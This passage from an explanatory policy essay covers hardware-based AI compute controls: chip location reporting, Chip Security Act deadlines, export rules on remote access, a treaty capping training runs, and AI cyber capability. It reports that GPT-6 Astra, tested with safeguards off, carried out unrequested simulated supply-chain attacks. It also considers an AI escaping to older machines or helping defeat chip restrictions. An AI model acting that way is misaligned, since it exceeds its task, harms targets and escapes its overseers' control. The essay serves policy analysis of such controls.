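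The chip industry's trade association called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could meet it. Nvidia did not confirm this, but on 30 November it said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a chip's location.

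TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server collects data and sends it to Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, the program can also use attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the program covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 1% of the stock Epoch counted. Nvidia has not announced a start date or a penalty for refusing.

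The Act's own deadlines are long. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a LessWrong post about the version the committee approved in March, worked out what they allow:

| Step | Deadline in the March 2026 version | Date if the Act passes in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security mechanism on exported chips | One year after the Act passes | December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years after the Act passes | December 2028 |
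| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce wants them | Up to two years after the assessment | December 2030 |

The first deadline was originally 180 days. Rehman has no legal training and says the post is not deeply researched, but the passages it quotes support this reading. Commerce could act before these deadlines. Rehman also objects that the text allows "periodic" inspections, because an owner could move smuggled chips before a predictable visit.

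A Chinese company can also use a chip that never leaves Malaysia, by renting it. The Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS, restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for chips it knows are destined for a data centre that will supply more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China and certain other countries. The units are trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so the limit is:

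12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure, about 750, and reports that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule can apply to chips installed years ago because it regulates how operators use them. New chips could not have been introduced that quickly. However, the limit is generous, since 758 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 38 days at the training speed assumed earlier.

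Policy has also moved in the opposite direction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped shipments of its H200 to China. A second measure in the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block more advanced chips. All these rules are meant to keep computing power from rivals, and they don't restrict what an American laboratory can train.

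### Limits on hardware by treaty

The idea of restricting hardware to hold back AI is older than the market for AI chips. In the essay *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren*, Anthony Berglas proposed limiting the production of ever more powerful computers to deny a future AI processing power. He later stopped believing that anyone could restrict hardware effectively or otherwise prevent AI of human ability. His original proposal would have had to cover ordinary processors, which were everywhere. Limiting AI chips is easier, but his doubts would apply again if home computers became powerful enough.

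Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that expects AI much smarter than humans to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their agreement would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. It sorts training runs by size:

| Operations in the training run | What the agreement requires |
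|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

People could go on using existing models. Anyone with more computing power in one place than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The reason for such a low number becomes clear from the training speed used above:

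time for 16 H100s to reach 10²²: 10²² ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

time to reach 10²⁴: about 1,800 days, or five years

A small unmonitored group could therefore exceed the lower limit within weeks but would need years to exceed the upper one. If algorithms improved threefold each year, after two years the same 16 chips could train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations today, in about 200 days. Because better algorithms would make a fixed limit less effective, Scher and colleagues would also restrict algorithm research. That may be the hardest part to verify, because a researcher can work on an algorithm with a notebook and a few chips.

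The agreement doesn't depend on new chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to them. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips would reduce the number of inspections. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but admit that the political will doesn't exist. They think a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

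### AI on both sides of the lock

AI may also affect how long any check remains secure. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. Its framework reserves that level for models that can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Anthropic had reported in April that its Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system.

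*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test of a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a simulated supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks matter for signed code because they can deliver malicious code with a genuine signature, as in the SolarWinds case. The targets were simulated, so the figures are a poor guide to how often such an attack would work on a real company.

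Defenders can use the same skill. Mozilla said in April 2026 that one release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. A browser maker can send fixes to most users within days. But PCs took years to stop accepting some faulty boot loaders, and nobody can fix a mistake in a chip's read-only code. Finding flaws faster therefore helps defenders of software that updates quickly, but on old hardware it mostly helps attackers.

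It is best to find a chip's flaws before manufacturing it. Intel began using mathematical proof more heavily after a division error in its 1994 Pentium processor cost the company $475 million. AI that writes proofs could extend this work, perhaps starting with a small circuit such as one of Petrie's security blocks, though a proof wouldn't stop an owner from altering the circuit. AI can't shorten every stage of chip production. Leading factories take about three months to process a batch of wafers, and engineers still have to test the result.

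AI seems likely to weaken a hurried scheme more than a careful one. If a government rushed a lock into millions of chips, an AI model released a year later might be able to break it.

### Every computer, every new AI chip, or a few data centres

Restricting every computer would do the most if it worked. It would cover gaming cards, leave a runaway AI fewer machines to use, and stop much ordinary malware. It would also take the longest, need an approver for nearly all the world's software, and still miss scripts unless every interpreter checked them. If adoption took as long as it did for the TPM, the restriction would arrive in the 2040s, too late under every forecast here except the Forecasting Research Institute's.

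A requirement for all new AI accelerators is more realistic. A few designers and factories, including Chinese ones, would have to cooperate, and the calculations above suggest that the requirement could cover most AI computing power by about 2032. That is roughly Metaculus's date for general AI and later than either AI Futures forecast. Even if those forecasts were right, the work would be useful because somebody would still have to control the chips after an automated coder existed. It would help little if such an AI had already escaped to older machines or helped its owner defeat the restrictions on new ones.

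Leading developers could begin much sooner in their own data centres. Heim estimated in 2023 that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, ordered more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. There are surely more now, but few of them train the most capable models. When developers rent chips, the cloud company can erase and check the firmware between customers and cut off anyone who breaks the rules.

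A developer could require signatures on the code that handles its most capable models, as the SL5 draft proposes, without waiting for every chip to change. This would protect the systems where a dangerous model is likely to exist first. It would restrain the developer itself only if an outsider held one of the signing keys, and no laboratory is required to allow this today.

Everyone else would be free to catch up. Suppose another group has 1% of a leading developer's computing power and learns of each improvement in algorithms. At a factor of three a year, it could match the leader's present model after n years, where:

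3ⁿ = 100, so n ≈ 4.2

The group would take less time if it bought more chips, and almost none if it stole the weights. Still, four years is about the most time CNAS allowed for strengthening the security features in AI chips. If a government started work now on both the chips and the checks in a few data centres, the checks could cover part of the wait for the chips.
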